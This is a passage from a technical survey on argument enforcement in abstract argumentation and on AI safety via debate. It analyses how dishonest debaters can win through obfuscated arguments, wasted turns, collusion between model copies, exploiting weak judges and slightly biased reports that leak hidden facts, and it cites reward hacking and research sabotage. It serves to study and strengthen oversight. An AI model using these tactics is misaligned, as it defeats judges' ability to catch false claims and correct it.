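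Strict enforcement under the complete semantics is hard because the target set must not defend any argument outside itself. Wallner and colleagues prove this with a gadget in which two arguments, $x$ and $\bar{x}$, each attack themselves, two members of the target set, and two arguments outside it. Two changes can make the target attack both $x$ and $\bar{x}$, but it then defends the two outside arguments and so is not complete. Three changes can add an attack from the target on one of the pair and delete the other's two attacks on the target. This leaves the outside arguments undefended, because the target does not attack their remaining attacker. A repair with the fewest changes must therefore choose between $x$ and $\bar{x}$, which corresponds to setting a variable to true or false. Many such gadgets together can encode a satisfiability problem.

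Under the grounded semantics, computing the grounded extension is easy, but even the non-strict version of enforcement is NP-complete because it is hard to choose where to make the changes. Under the preferred semantics, the strict version also requires ruling out every larger admissible set, which puts it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Status enforcement can be harder still. Baumann and colleagues list its skeptical form under the preferred semantics as $\Sigma_3^p$-complete.

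Wallner and colleagues show that non-strict enforcement with at most $k$ new attacks is NP-complete under the complete, preferred and stable semantics when the new arguments come from a fixed list.

Their solver uses maximum satisfiability, which extends satisfiability with hard conditions that a solution must meet and soft conditions, of which it should meet as many as possible. The hard conditions require the target to belong to an extension. Each soft condition requires one pair of arguments to stay as it is, with or without an attack, so the best solution changes the fewest attacks. For the strict preferred and semi-stable versions, the solver also uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, as the algorithms for incomplete frameworks do.

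They tested it on random graphs, with 400 problems for each graph size and a limit of 900 seconds per problem. With the best underlying solver, most of the NP-complete problems with 350 arguments took less than a second. For strict enforcement under the preferred semantics, most problems with 175 arguments took less than a second. The stage semantics selects conflict-free sets that, together with the arguments they attack, cover as much of the graph as possible. Under this semantics, most problems with only 25 arguments were not solved within the time limit.

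The only earlier program available for comparison, by Coste-Marquis and colleagues, handled just the stable semantics. It used integer programming, which the strict version does not need, as Wallner and colleagues' results show. Random graphs with randomly chosen targets may not resemble disputes in which someone has a reason to want a particular claim accepted.

### Choosing from a stock of arguments

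So far the party could add any argument it needed. Suppose instead that it has a finite stock of unstated arguments, that everyone agrees what these would attack, and that nobody else will say anything more. This gives an incomplete framework, as with Mailly and Rossit's argumentation universe, but here the party chooses the completion, so it can get a claim accepted exactly when the claim is possibly accepted.

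Baumann and colleagues mention the connection between enforcement and possible acceptance only informally, but their equivalence follows from the definitions. If the party can also decide whether certain attacks hold, those attacks are uncertain elements too.

A party that can freely invent new arguments can enforce any single argument that does not attack itself. But if it can only add arguments from a fixed stock, deciding whether it can enforce a given argument is as hard as the possible acceptance problem, which is NP-complete under the grounded semantics.

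### When the other side may also speak

An opponent may also have unstated arguments. Control argumentation frameworks divide the graph into a fixed part, an uncertain part and a control part. The agent chooses which control arguments to use but has no influence over the uncertain part. A choice succeeds if the target is accepted in every completion of the resulting graph. Depending on the version, the target must belong to every extension of each completion or to at least one extension of each.

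Stating $f$ succeeds in this sense when $e$ is uncertain, but other replies may help in some completions and hurt in others. Suppose the same inspector wrote both the report that found rust only on the railings and the low estimate for a new bridge. The opponents may argue ($u$) that he is incompetent, which attacks $d_1$ but also their own cost objection, $b_2$. The supporters have a contractor's survey ($w$), which found that the girders are sound but also that the estimate does include demolition, so $w$ attacks both $b_1$ and $d_2$.

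| | $u$ is absent | $u$ is present |
|---|---|---|
| supporters do not state $w$ | $c$ is in | $c$ is out |
| supporters state $w$ | $c$ is out | $c$ is in |

Whatever the opponents do, one of the supporters' two choices gets $c$ accepted, but neither works in both cases. The supporters can therefore guarantee that $c$ is accepted only if they choose after learning whether the opponents use $u$. A control framework is controllable only if a single choice works in every completion, so this one is not. A weaker notion requires success in only one completion, and either choice here would meet it.

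Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis applied these frameworks to negotiation in 2019. As Baumann and colleagues describe it, each agent keeps an ordinary framework of its own arguments and a control framework that models the other agent. To win support for an offer, an agent looks for an argument that the other already knows and that favours the offer. If this argument is accepted in every completion of the control framework, the agent makes the offer. If not, it looks for arguments of its own that would ensure acceptance, and sends them with the offer.

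In experiments, these control arguments raised the rate of agreement even when much of the model was uncertain. The model may omit arguments that the other agent has, so a choice that succeeds in every completion can still fail in the actual negotiation. If it does, the other agent explains its refusal, the first agent adds the missing argument to its model, and the negotiation continues.

In strategic argumentation, which Governatori, Maher and Olivieri survey in a 2021 handbook chapter, two players share a public set of arguments, and each has a private set that the other cannot see. On each turn, a player must give the disputed claim the status they want by stating some of their private arguments. A player who cannot do so loses.

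Choosing such a move is hard even without thinking ahead, because the player must solve the same problem as the party with a fixed stock.

A move that succeeds now may also lose the game later, because a stated argument stays public and the opponent can build on it. If the supporters answer $u$ with $w$, $c$ is in, but $d_2$ is now out and only $u$ keeps the cost objection $b_2$ out. If the opponent can then refute $u$, which the opponent introduced, $b_2$ is back in and the opponent wins the point. The supporters could not have foreseen this without knowing the opponent's private arguments.

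### Speakers cannot add whatever they like

A change that adds few attacks can still be hard to make. One attack may require evidence that doesn't exist, while three others may follow from a single document in the town archive. As described earlier, Prakken objects that an argument's internal structure limits which additions are possible and determines what else comes with them.

One response is to keep the abstract graph and restrict which changes are allowed. Wallner has studied several families of structural constraints on these changes. Baumann and colleagues single out constraints that are implications, such as the rule that if $a$ is part of a larger argument $b$, any new argument that attacks $a$ must also attack $b$.

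Suppose the opponents have stated $e$, and the supporters consider discrediting the engineer's survey, on which both $b_1$ and $d_2$ rely, as in the earlier example. Without constraints, this plan requires one attack, on $b_1$. With the implication, it requires three, on $b_1$, $d_2$ and the revived $b_2$. Answering $e$ with the photographs still requires only one.

The solver of Wallner and colleagues can account for some of this. Hard conditions can require or forbid particular attacks, and weights can penalize some changes more than others. Someone who knows what the arguments say still has to supply these conditions and weights, and the plan with the lowest total penalty is only as realistic as those inputs.

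Borg and Bex (2021) work with structured arguments and enforce formulas, the statements that arguments support, instead of the arguments themselves. This is often closer to what a speaker wants. After $e$, the supporters can get $d_1$ accepted again only by answering the complaint about the inspector. But if they only need to get the statement that the girders are sound accepted, the X-ray supports it equally well, and $d_1$ can stay rejected. The opponents' task becomes harder because they have to defeat every argument for that statement, not just the one the supporters used first.

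## What an unanswered argument shows in an AI debate

When the judge of an AI debate rules, one side's last argument is usually unanswered. In the bridge debate, nobody has replied to $d_1$, about the inspection, or to $d_2$, about the cost of demolition, so both are in and so is $c$. A judge who accepts whatever still stands treats the revealed part of the graph as the whole graph. If there is a good case for $e$, the complaint about the inspector's vantage point, but nobody makes it, this judge approves a repair that they would reject if they saw the full graph.

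### Four premises about the opponent and the judge

The judge could defend this practice by pointing to the opponent. If there were a good answer to $d_1$, the other system would have given it. This defence needs four premises:

1. The opponent wants to win.
2. If a winning rebuttal exists, the opponent can find it.
3. The opponent can state it within the limits of the debate.
4. The judge will recognise that it succeeds.

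If all four hold, an argument that still stands at the end has no winning rebuttal. Irving and colleagues rely on this in their rule for ending a debate. They say it should end when one system resigns because it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind, regardless of how certain the judge already feels.

Irving and colleagues also describe a game in which the judge can learn from a claim that goes unchallenged. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything about it, and each may reveal one pixel, which they cannot fake. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green because it belongs to the cat's eye. If that were false, Bob could reveal the pixel and win, so by not revealing it he admits that she is right, and the judge learns the colour without seeing it. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in informal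 play, but they left formal experiments for later.

In practice, each premise holds only with some probability. Let $r$ be the judge's initial probability that a winning rebuttal exists, and let $s$ be the probability that, if it exists, the opponent uses it and the judge recognises it. Assuming that the judge never falls for a bad rebuttal, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a winning rebuttal exists even though the argument still stands:

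$$P(\text{rebuttal exists} \mid \text{argument stands}) = \frac{r(1-s)}{1-rs}$$

If $r$ is one half and each of the four premises holds with probability 0.9 given the ones before it, then $s = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, and the probability that the judge has missed something is about 26 per cent. With 0.99 for each premise, it is about 4 per cent. Silence is evidence in both cases, but it is weaker evidence when the premises are less reliable.

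A debater's silence is weaker evidence that an argument has no answer if the rules allow debaters to leave arguments unanswered. Competitive debaters lose marks for leaving any of the other side's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues want a different rule, under which exposing a flaw in one argument is enough to win, however many the opponent gave. This keeps debates short. But suppose the opponents of the repair raise both $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the supporter shows only that $b_2$ is misleading. The supporter can win under this rule while $b_1$ stands unanswered, although the labelling rules would label $c$ out. So the judge cannot infer from the supporter's silence that $b_1$ has no answer.

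### What one line of perfect play can decide

Complexity theory shows how far the inference could reach if the premises held. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and ask which questions it could decide by hearing one debate between perfect players. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, Alice wins exactly when she has a statement that survives every possible reply. This is the "there is, for all" pattern of $\Sigma_2^p$, and each further statement adds a quantifier:

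$$q \in L \iff \exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\, H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and it contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy. The same judge could decide only problems in P without help, and only problems in NP with a single system presenting evidence.

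Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and she answers 18 below 64 and 14 from 64 upwards. The first number is right, but the second is one too high, so Bob disputes it. Alice then splits the upper half in the same way. Seven halvings reduce the dispute to a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice must call prime and the judge can test.

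The judge does some additions and one primality test but never checks that there are 18 primes below 64. The judge accepts this figure because Bob could have won by disputing it if it were false. The theorem relies on the same inference from silence at every step where play could have branched. For numbers up to $2^n$, the debate needs $n$ halvings, while the best known direct count of the primes takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps. Likewise, perfect players on a tree of arguments would reach the root's correct label in one line of play, even where a certificate would fill many pages.

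The theorem assumes the four premises, so it is not evidence for them. In its setting, the debaters have unlimited computing power, the debate is long enough, and the judge makes no mistake in the final test. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### An opponent that wants to win

The reward in debate is zero-sum, so a system that leaves its opponent's false claim unchallenged gives up reward. Kovařík and Carey, in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that this incentive to challenge false claims disappears under other rewards. For instance, if both systems gain when both answers look good, each has a reason not to point out the other's mistakes.

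Current models may also be reluctant to argue for something false. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, cite earlier findings that models trained on human feedback often refuse to defend incorrect positions. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to argue consistently for their assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position. Tests with reluctant debaters make debate look safer than it would be against a system that lies willingly.

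In the basic game, the two systems may also choose the same answer. If they are copies of one model and share a mistake, neither has a reason to attack it, so the judge hears no objection.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* (2020) after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They had fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments.

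Their simplest case concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits chosen to be very hard to factor. The question is whether it has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that it does, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor above $X$.

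The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one to challenge could also factor the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one divides the chosen range into smaller ranges and claims that each contains no factor. This repeats until the range is small enough for the judge to check, and the judge almost always finds no factor there.

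The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the argument, but the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the primality test is reliable. If the judge counts this objection as a refutation, it defeats every long argument, including the sound ones. If the judge ignores it, a debater can win with a long argument that has one hidden flaw.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is hard and checking the proof is easier, so a failure to find a mistake in the proof would be stronger evidence. They found the problem harder to remove from questions about physics, such as one about icebergs. For every physics question they studied, they could build dishonest arguments that they could not distinguish from honest ones. Their method starts with the answer to be defended and adds a related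 claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from this claim to the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, a debater defending a wrong answer has probably made several false assumptions without knowing which ones are false.

A judge can learn little from checking a few steps of a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any step is wrong. The judge thinks it equally likely that all the steps are right and that exactly one is wrong, and nobody knows where a mistake would be. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds no fault. A sound argument would always pass this test and a flawed one would pass 99 per cent of the time, so the judge's confidence rises only from 50 to 50.25 per cent. Suppose instead that the argument fails only if 100 or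 more of its steps are wrong. A failed argument would then pass ten checks at most about 35 per cent of the time, and the judge's confidence would rise from 50 to at least 74 per cent.

Barnes and Christiano make a similar distinction. They think judges can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They say that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, debate supports conclusions in the complexity class MA instead of PSPACE. In MA, one prover supplies a written proof and a polynomial-time verifier checks it using random choices, so the honest debater might as well write out the whole argument for someone to check.

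Requiring an argument that a layperson could check step by step excludes a good deal of expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justified in 90 per cent confidence without being able to write down such an argument. Some of their confidence comes from experience with many similar cases. The same may be true of an AI system, and the concepts it uses won't necessarily help it find a flaw in an argument built from other concepts.

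If the opponent has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw and the other premises still hold with probability 0.9, the formula for silence gives only a small drop in the chance that a rebuttal exists, from 50 to 49.8 per cent, when the argument goes unanswered. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also describes obfuscation as an obstacle to existing recursive protocols, in which debaters break a problem into simpler ones. Later protocols try to avoid this obstacle by changing what an honest debater has to show.

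### Rebuttals that do not fit

A system may be able to refute a claim but lack the space to do it. This limit was severe in the 2018 digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, where the judge saw only four or six pixels. The judge's accuracy was 48.2 per cent with four random pixels and 59.4 per cent with six. It rose to 85.2 and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels.

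These figures overstate the gain, because the judge working alone chose among ten digits, while the judge of a debate chose between only the two digits the debaters had named. In a harder version, the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. Accuracy in that version was 59.7 per cent with four pixels and 74.4 per cent with six. The debaters were also close to ideal players, since they were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge freely.

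The successful lies show why an unanswered claim can still be false. Most involved the digits 8 and 9, as when a debater passed off a 5 as an 8. An honest debater could have disproved the 8 by revealing an empty spot where its line should run, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit.

Kovařík and Carey turned this experiment into a general model. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing $N$ features each. They can reveal only true values, on the assumption that the judge could check a feature and punish a lie. The judge starts with accurate probabilities for the possible worlds and updates them correctly, so any error comes from what the debaters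 leave out.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate gives the right result, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. This guarantee no longer holds with $N+1$ relevant features, where the error in the worst world can be 1, the maximum. For some questions, the average error is one half.

Suppose the claim is that all eleven girders of a bridge are in perfect condition, and each side may present ten findings. The claim is true, but the judge starts out believing that perfect girders are extremely rare. The supporter proves that ten are perfect, the opponent presents ten findings about the weather and the traffic, and the judge still believes that the last girder has a defect. If the judge had instead given each girder an even chance of being perfect, the final probability that the claim is true would be one half. In both cases the supporter knows that the eleventh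 girder is perfect but cannot present another finding to prove it.

For other questions, the result stays open until the last feature appears. Suppose the answer depends on whether the number of defective girders is odd or even, and the judge thinks each girder is equally likely to be sound or defective. The judge's probability for either answer stays at one half until the judge knows about every girder. If the judge expects defects to be rare but there are many, each new defect reverses a confident opinion, so whoever speaks last wins, as in the attack chain.

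Dishonest debaters can also use up their opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to the question. Neither affects the judge's estimate until someone mentions one of them. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate falls to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has several parts, the honest debater needs several turns to answer a problem raised in one.

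The judge can detect some of these failures by running the debate twice, with each side going last once, and comparing the final beliefs. In this model, the possible error is at least half the difference between them. If the judge ends at 0.9 when the supporters speak last and at 0.5 when the opponents do, the verdict may be wrong by at least 0.2. However, agreement between the two runs does not show that the verdict is right. With the eleven perfect girders, the judge ends near zero in either order, although the true answer is 1.

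The model also includes cases where the judge can limit how much the unrevealed facts could matter. Suppose each fact is independent evidence, so that its weight adds to the log-odds of the claim, and both sides present their strongest facts first. Then none of a debater's remaining facts can outweigh the last one that debater presented. If there are 20 relevant facts, each side has revealed five, and the last fact from each side shifted the log-odds by at most 0.2, the remaining ten can shift them by at most 2 in total. A judge who has reached log-odds of 3, or a probability of about 95 per cent, could not fall below 73 per cent after hearing every fact.

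A similar guarantee holds when later features matter less. Kovařík and Carey let each statement reveal only one binary digit of a feature, and assume that the $i$-th feature can change the answer by at most $L/2^i$. The error is then at most $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt{N}\rfloor}$. With $L = 1$ and 25 statements from each side, this bound is $1/32$, or about 3 per cent. Both guarantees require the judge to know in advance how much an unstated fact could change the answer.

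### How well judges recognise a good rebuttal

If the judge does not understand a rebuttal, the original argument still stands. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) makes the same point about flaws that a debater exposes, and it tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. Irving and colleagues had already worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

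Carro and colleagues designed their experiments around this worry. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements on each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. About half the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a mistaken one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to be wrong about how the United States regulated them. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after reading it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single system that argued for one assigned answer. In all, 507 people took part.

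| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| one person, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | no |
| groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | yes |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

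Debate helped people, but more than two in five of them still chose the false statement after an opponent had argued against it three times. Recognition is therefore well below the 0.9 assumed above, at least for non-experts who read a few hundred words on an unfamiliar subject. The results for models varied too much to support a general claim, and Gemma, a small open model, did worse after reading the debates.

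When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, to hold a mistaken general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. With a correct belief, its accuracy rose slightly, from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent. Debate tended to reinforce this judge's initial belief. The effect depends on the model, since debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a mistaken belief from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent.

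Earlier experiments were equally mixed. As Carro and colleagues recount, short debates about reading passages did not help judges in 2022 tests. In 2023, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, and in 2024, debates between strong models helped weaker judges in the same situation. Another 2024 study, with no hidden text, found that debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. More recent research uses debate to train systems. Self-play has raised judges' accuracy, and one 2026 experiment found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a system earns reward without doing the intended task. In another, training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical answers, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

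Jiang and colleagues suspect that making the models compete is itself a problem when the judge is weak. They used expert-level questions on which two strong models gave different answers, one of them correct. After a standard debate, weaker judges were right 49.2 per cent of the time, which is about chance. In an alternative procedure, the models looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer. Judges were then right 62.1 per cent of the time.

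This procedure no longer assumes that the opponent wants to win. If a model drops its objection, the judge has to take this as a sign that the other answer persuaded the model. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both procedures are vulnerable to a dishonest model. Their comparison therefore shows what cooperation adds when the models are trustworthy, while debate is meant for cases where they may not be.

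### True arguments chosen for another purpose

Even if silence leads the judge to the right verdict, the debaters may have presented an unfair selection of the evidence. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater that has several ways to win and chooses among them to serve a second goal. Suppose the bridge should be repaired, and the supporter can prove it with any of several true arguments but always picks those that make one contractor look good. The council reaches the right decision about the bridge but also ends up favouring that contractor. The opponent has no reason to object, since attacking true statements about the contractor would not help it win.

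Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol in which one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other can stop the debate to dispute any of them. The judge overrules a report only if it is wrong by more than a certain margin, so the first debater can bias each report slightly without losing. They measure how much the transcript reveals about a hidden fact that is irrelevant to the question. The amount grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the bias, until the transcript fully reveals the fact. Many small biases can therefore convey a lot together, even though each would survive a challenge.

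As a partial remedy, they let the opponent look for deviations that persist over several rounds. This leaves less room for steady bias but gives the judge more work, and they do not claim that it stops all leaks. Their theorem concerns information about an unrelated fact. It does not show that a debater can cause a false verdict by selecting true evidence, as happens in Kovařík and Carey's model when the debate is too short.

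### Reporting more than a winner

A judge who only names a winner cannot say that the outcome depends on something nobody checked. Some debate designs provide ways to express this uncertainty. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a system that admits ignorance, provided it can defend the admission. In a debate limited to 100 moves, Alice might claim that a game will take too long to resolve. She then plays to delay while Bob plays to win. If Bob wins within the limit, he has shown that her claim was false. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), a language model rules on each challenge and its rebuttal, and "unresolved" is one of three possible rulings.

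An incomplete framework could make such a report more exact. No published method seems to treat the transcript of an AI safety debate as an incomplete framework, so the following procedure is an untested proposal.

1. Mark as certain the stated arguments and attacks that the judge has checked. Mailly defines certain elements as those that an agent is sure of, and here the agent is the judge.
2. Mark as uncertain the stated arguments and attacks that the judge could not check.
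3. Add, also as uncertain, any unstated arguments that the judge, a debater or an outside critic can name.
4. Report whether the claim is necessarily accepted, not possibly accepted, or possibly but not necessarily accepted. In the last case the verdict is unsettled, and the judge also lists the elements that are still relevant.

In the bridge example, suppose the judge accepts the five stated arguments but wonders where the inspector stood. The judge adds $e$ as uncertain, and the supporter responds by citing the photographs, $f$, which nobody has yet found. The claim is now possibly but not necessarily accepted. The judge therefore reports that the repair is justified unless the complaint is sound and the photographs are missing, rather than announcing that the supporter won. The debaters can use their next turns to address those two points.

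Parts of this procedure already exist. *An Interleaving Semantics of the Timed Concurrent Language for Argumentation* (2023) models debates with a universe of possible arguments and a smaller set that the participants have adopted. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, use language models to extract arguments, attacks and supporting links from the text of a debate, then compute each argument's strength. Their graph contains only the arguments expressed in the text, but the proposal also needs arguments that are missing from the text.

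Building a graph does not guarantee a better decision. On the debate tasks in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, a method that computes numerical argument strengths from the graph was right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.0 per cent for a model that decided directly and 75.4 per cent for a qualitative version of the graph method. The numerical method helped most where the direct model was unsure, which is some reason to use graphs for doubtful cases. The qualitative version's lower score suggests that labels without degrees of strength may lose useful information.

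Kovařík and Carey want to know how arguments relate to the world, so they consider Dung's frameworks, which take the arguments and attacks as given, less relevant to AI debate. The proposal has the same limitation. If the judge wrongly marks the inspection report as certain, every completion contains that mistake, and the claim may be necessarily accepted even though it is false.

Its main weakness is that it requires a list of the unexplored arguments. In the holiday debate, the claim is that the user should go to Alaska. The judge could rely on the transcript alone, or add one uncertain and otherwise unknown reply to the latest argument.

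| Latest argument | Alaska, from the transcript alone | Alaska, if an unknown reply may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska is the best choice | in | unsettled |
| Bali is better | out | unsettled |
| the passport will not arrive in time | in | unsettled |
| an expedited service takes two weeks | out | unsettled |

The report is informative only if someone can name the arguments that might matter. It just restates the verdict if it assumes there are no unknown replies, and it is always "unsettled" if it allows one to every argument.

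Asking the debaters for the list creates a new incentive problem. The losing side benefits from an unsettled verdict and can name possible rebuttals far more quickly than anyone can investigate them, while the winning side benefits from naming none. Barnes and Christiano's rules suggest a partial solution. To stop debaters from asking the same question endlessly, the rules deduct a small part of the score for choosing which branch to open next. A judge could make a similar deduction for adding an uncertain argument and restore the points if the argument turns out to be relevant. However, too large a deduction would discourage debaters from raising sincere doubts, and a deduction of any size would not help with an objection that neither system has thought of.

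Alternatively, the judge could require positive evidence before accepting anything. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a person checks details of a single system's argument. Each passed check adds evidence for the claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if the budget runs out before there is enough evidence, so silence never counts in the claim's favour. If each check would expose a false claim at least half the time, requiring seven passed checks brings the chance of accepting a false claim below 1 per cent. But a true claim that passes each check with probability 0.98 passes all seven only about 87 per cent of the time.

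Zhang and colleagues need to know the chance that each check will expose a false claim, whatever the system outputs. This is possible when a conference schedule has a fixed list of requirements and the person picks one at random to check. For the bridge, someone would first have to list everything that could make the repair a mistake, and the judge of the debate doesn't have that list.

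## Debate protocols that limit how much one sub-claim can change

The thousand-step argument in the previous section was hard to check because one wrong step could defeat it and nobody knew which one. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the same difficulty for any computation that repeatedly consults a black box, something that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. The paper's main example of a black box is human judgement. If the result depends on every answer being right, a checker has to verify every answer.

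They solve this by requiring that the result stay the same unless more than a small share of the answers are wrong. Random checks then work as they did for the argument that failed only if 100 of its steps were wrong, and the number of checks needed depends on the share of wrong answers allowed, not on the total number of answers. Under this condition, one untrusted system is enough, without an opponent. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the system must first send a checksum of its answers, which makes them hard to change after the checker chooses which ones to see.

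Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes can reverse doesn't mean much. Debate protocol designers arrived at a similar condition in stages.

### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each step follows from a few earlier ones, so Bob can redo the steps in order until one fails. He never has to solve a problem harder than the argument, such as factoring a large number. An honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

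Human judges disagree, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study on the grounds that, by her estimate, three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

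Small errors in such probabilities could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore assumes that shifting the probability of every human answer by at most $\delta$ shifts the probability of the final result by less than $K\delta$. The number of judgements grows with $K^2$. Even with $K = 1$, the protocol as written takes millions of samples to check one disputed step, so the constant number of judgements is large.

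The main limitation is that Alice must be able to write out the whole argument in a form a patient human could check. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, then after three rounds of splitting the argument has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ statements at the bottom. The judge reads only one of them, but Alice has to write them all and Bob may have to go through them all.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

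*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that again opens one branch at a time but no longer relies on the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's probability.
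2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other.
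5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim as the claim.
6. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Whatever Alice gains after the opening, Bob loses, and the stakes rise at every level.

As an example of an obfuscated argument, suppose Alice claims that a number has no factor in any of ten ranges. Both debaters know that exactly one range contains a factor, but not which one. Bob says that the claim is false and that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. His statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. Whichever range she picks, he gave it a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and she can't tell for which range that estimate is badly wrong.

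If the number is prime and Alice is telling the truth, a dishonest Bob can say exactly the same things. He is completely wrong about the claim, but only 10 percentage points wrong about each range and, if he repeats the trick, 1 point wrong at the next level down. So Alice's honest argument and her dishonest one look nearly the same to the judge.

The protocol therefore needs to split claims so that small errors in the sub-claims cause only small errors in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, no matter how the errors are correlated. The protocol raises the stakes by a factor of $\rho$ at each level, so that an honest Alice wins more when Bob's error is finally exposed than she lost earlier.

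If Alice can answer every sub-claim and all her splits are $\rho$-stable, she can get an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, whatever Bob does. If she lies, some strategy for Bob limits her average reward to about $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit applies whether or not the splits are stable. When the only available splits are unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but it still gives Alice no reason to lie.

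Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so she must commit to hers before he responds, an arrangement that game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The guarantee holds only on average over questions, so the result on any particular one may be wrong. The proof shows that a strategy of limited size exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. The bound on the strategy's size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about $10^{89}$ for a split into 99 sub-claims, so the protocol is practical only for narrow splits.

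The 2025 version also contained a mistake. It defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones, and the main theorem did not follow from that definition. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and joined the paper as authors. The July 2026 revision uses the probability of each sub-claim taken alone, as above.

The theorems do not show whether training would lead real systems to these strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, outlines an argument that an AI research agent trained by debate would not sabotage its company's research. Two of its premises are that the agent has become good at debate and that being good at debate implies being mostly honest. The theorems are relevant to the second premise.

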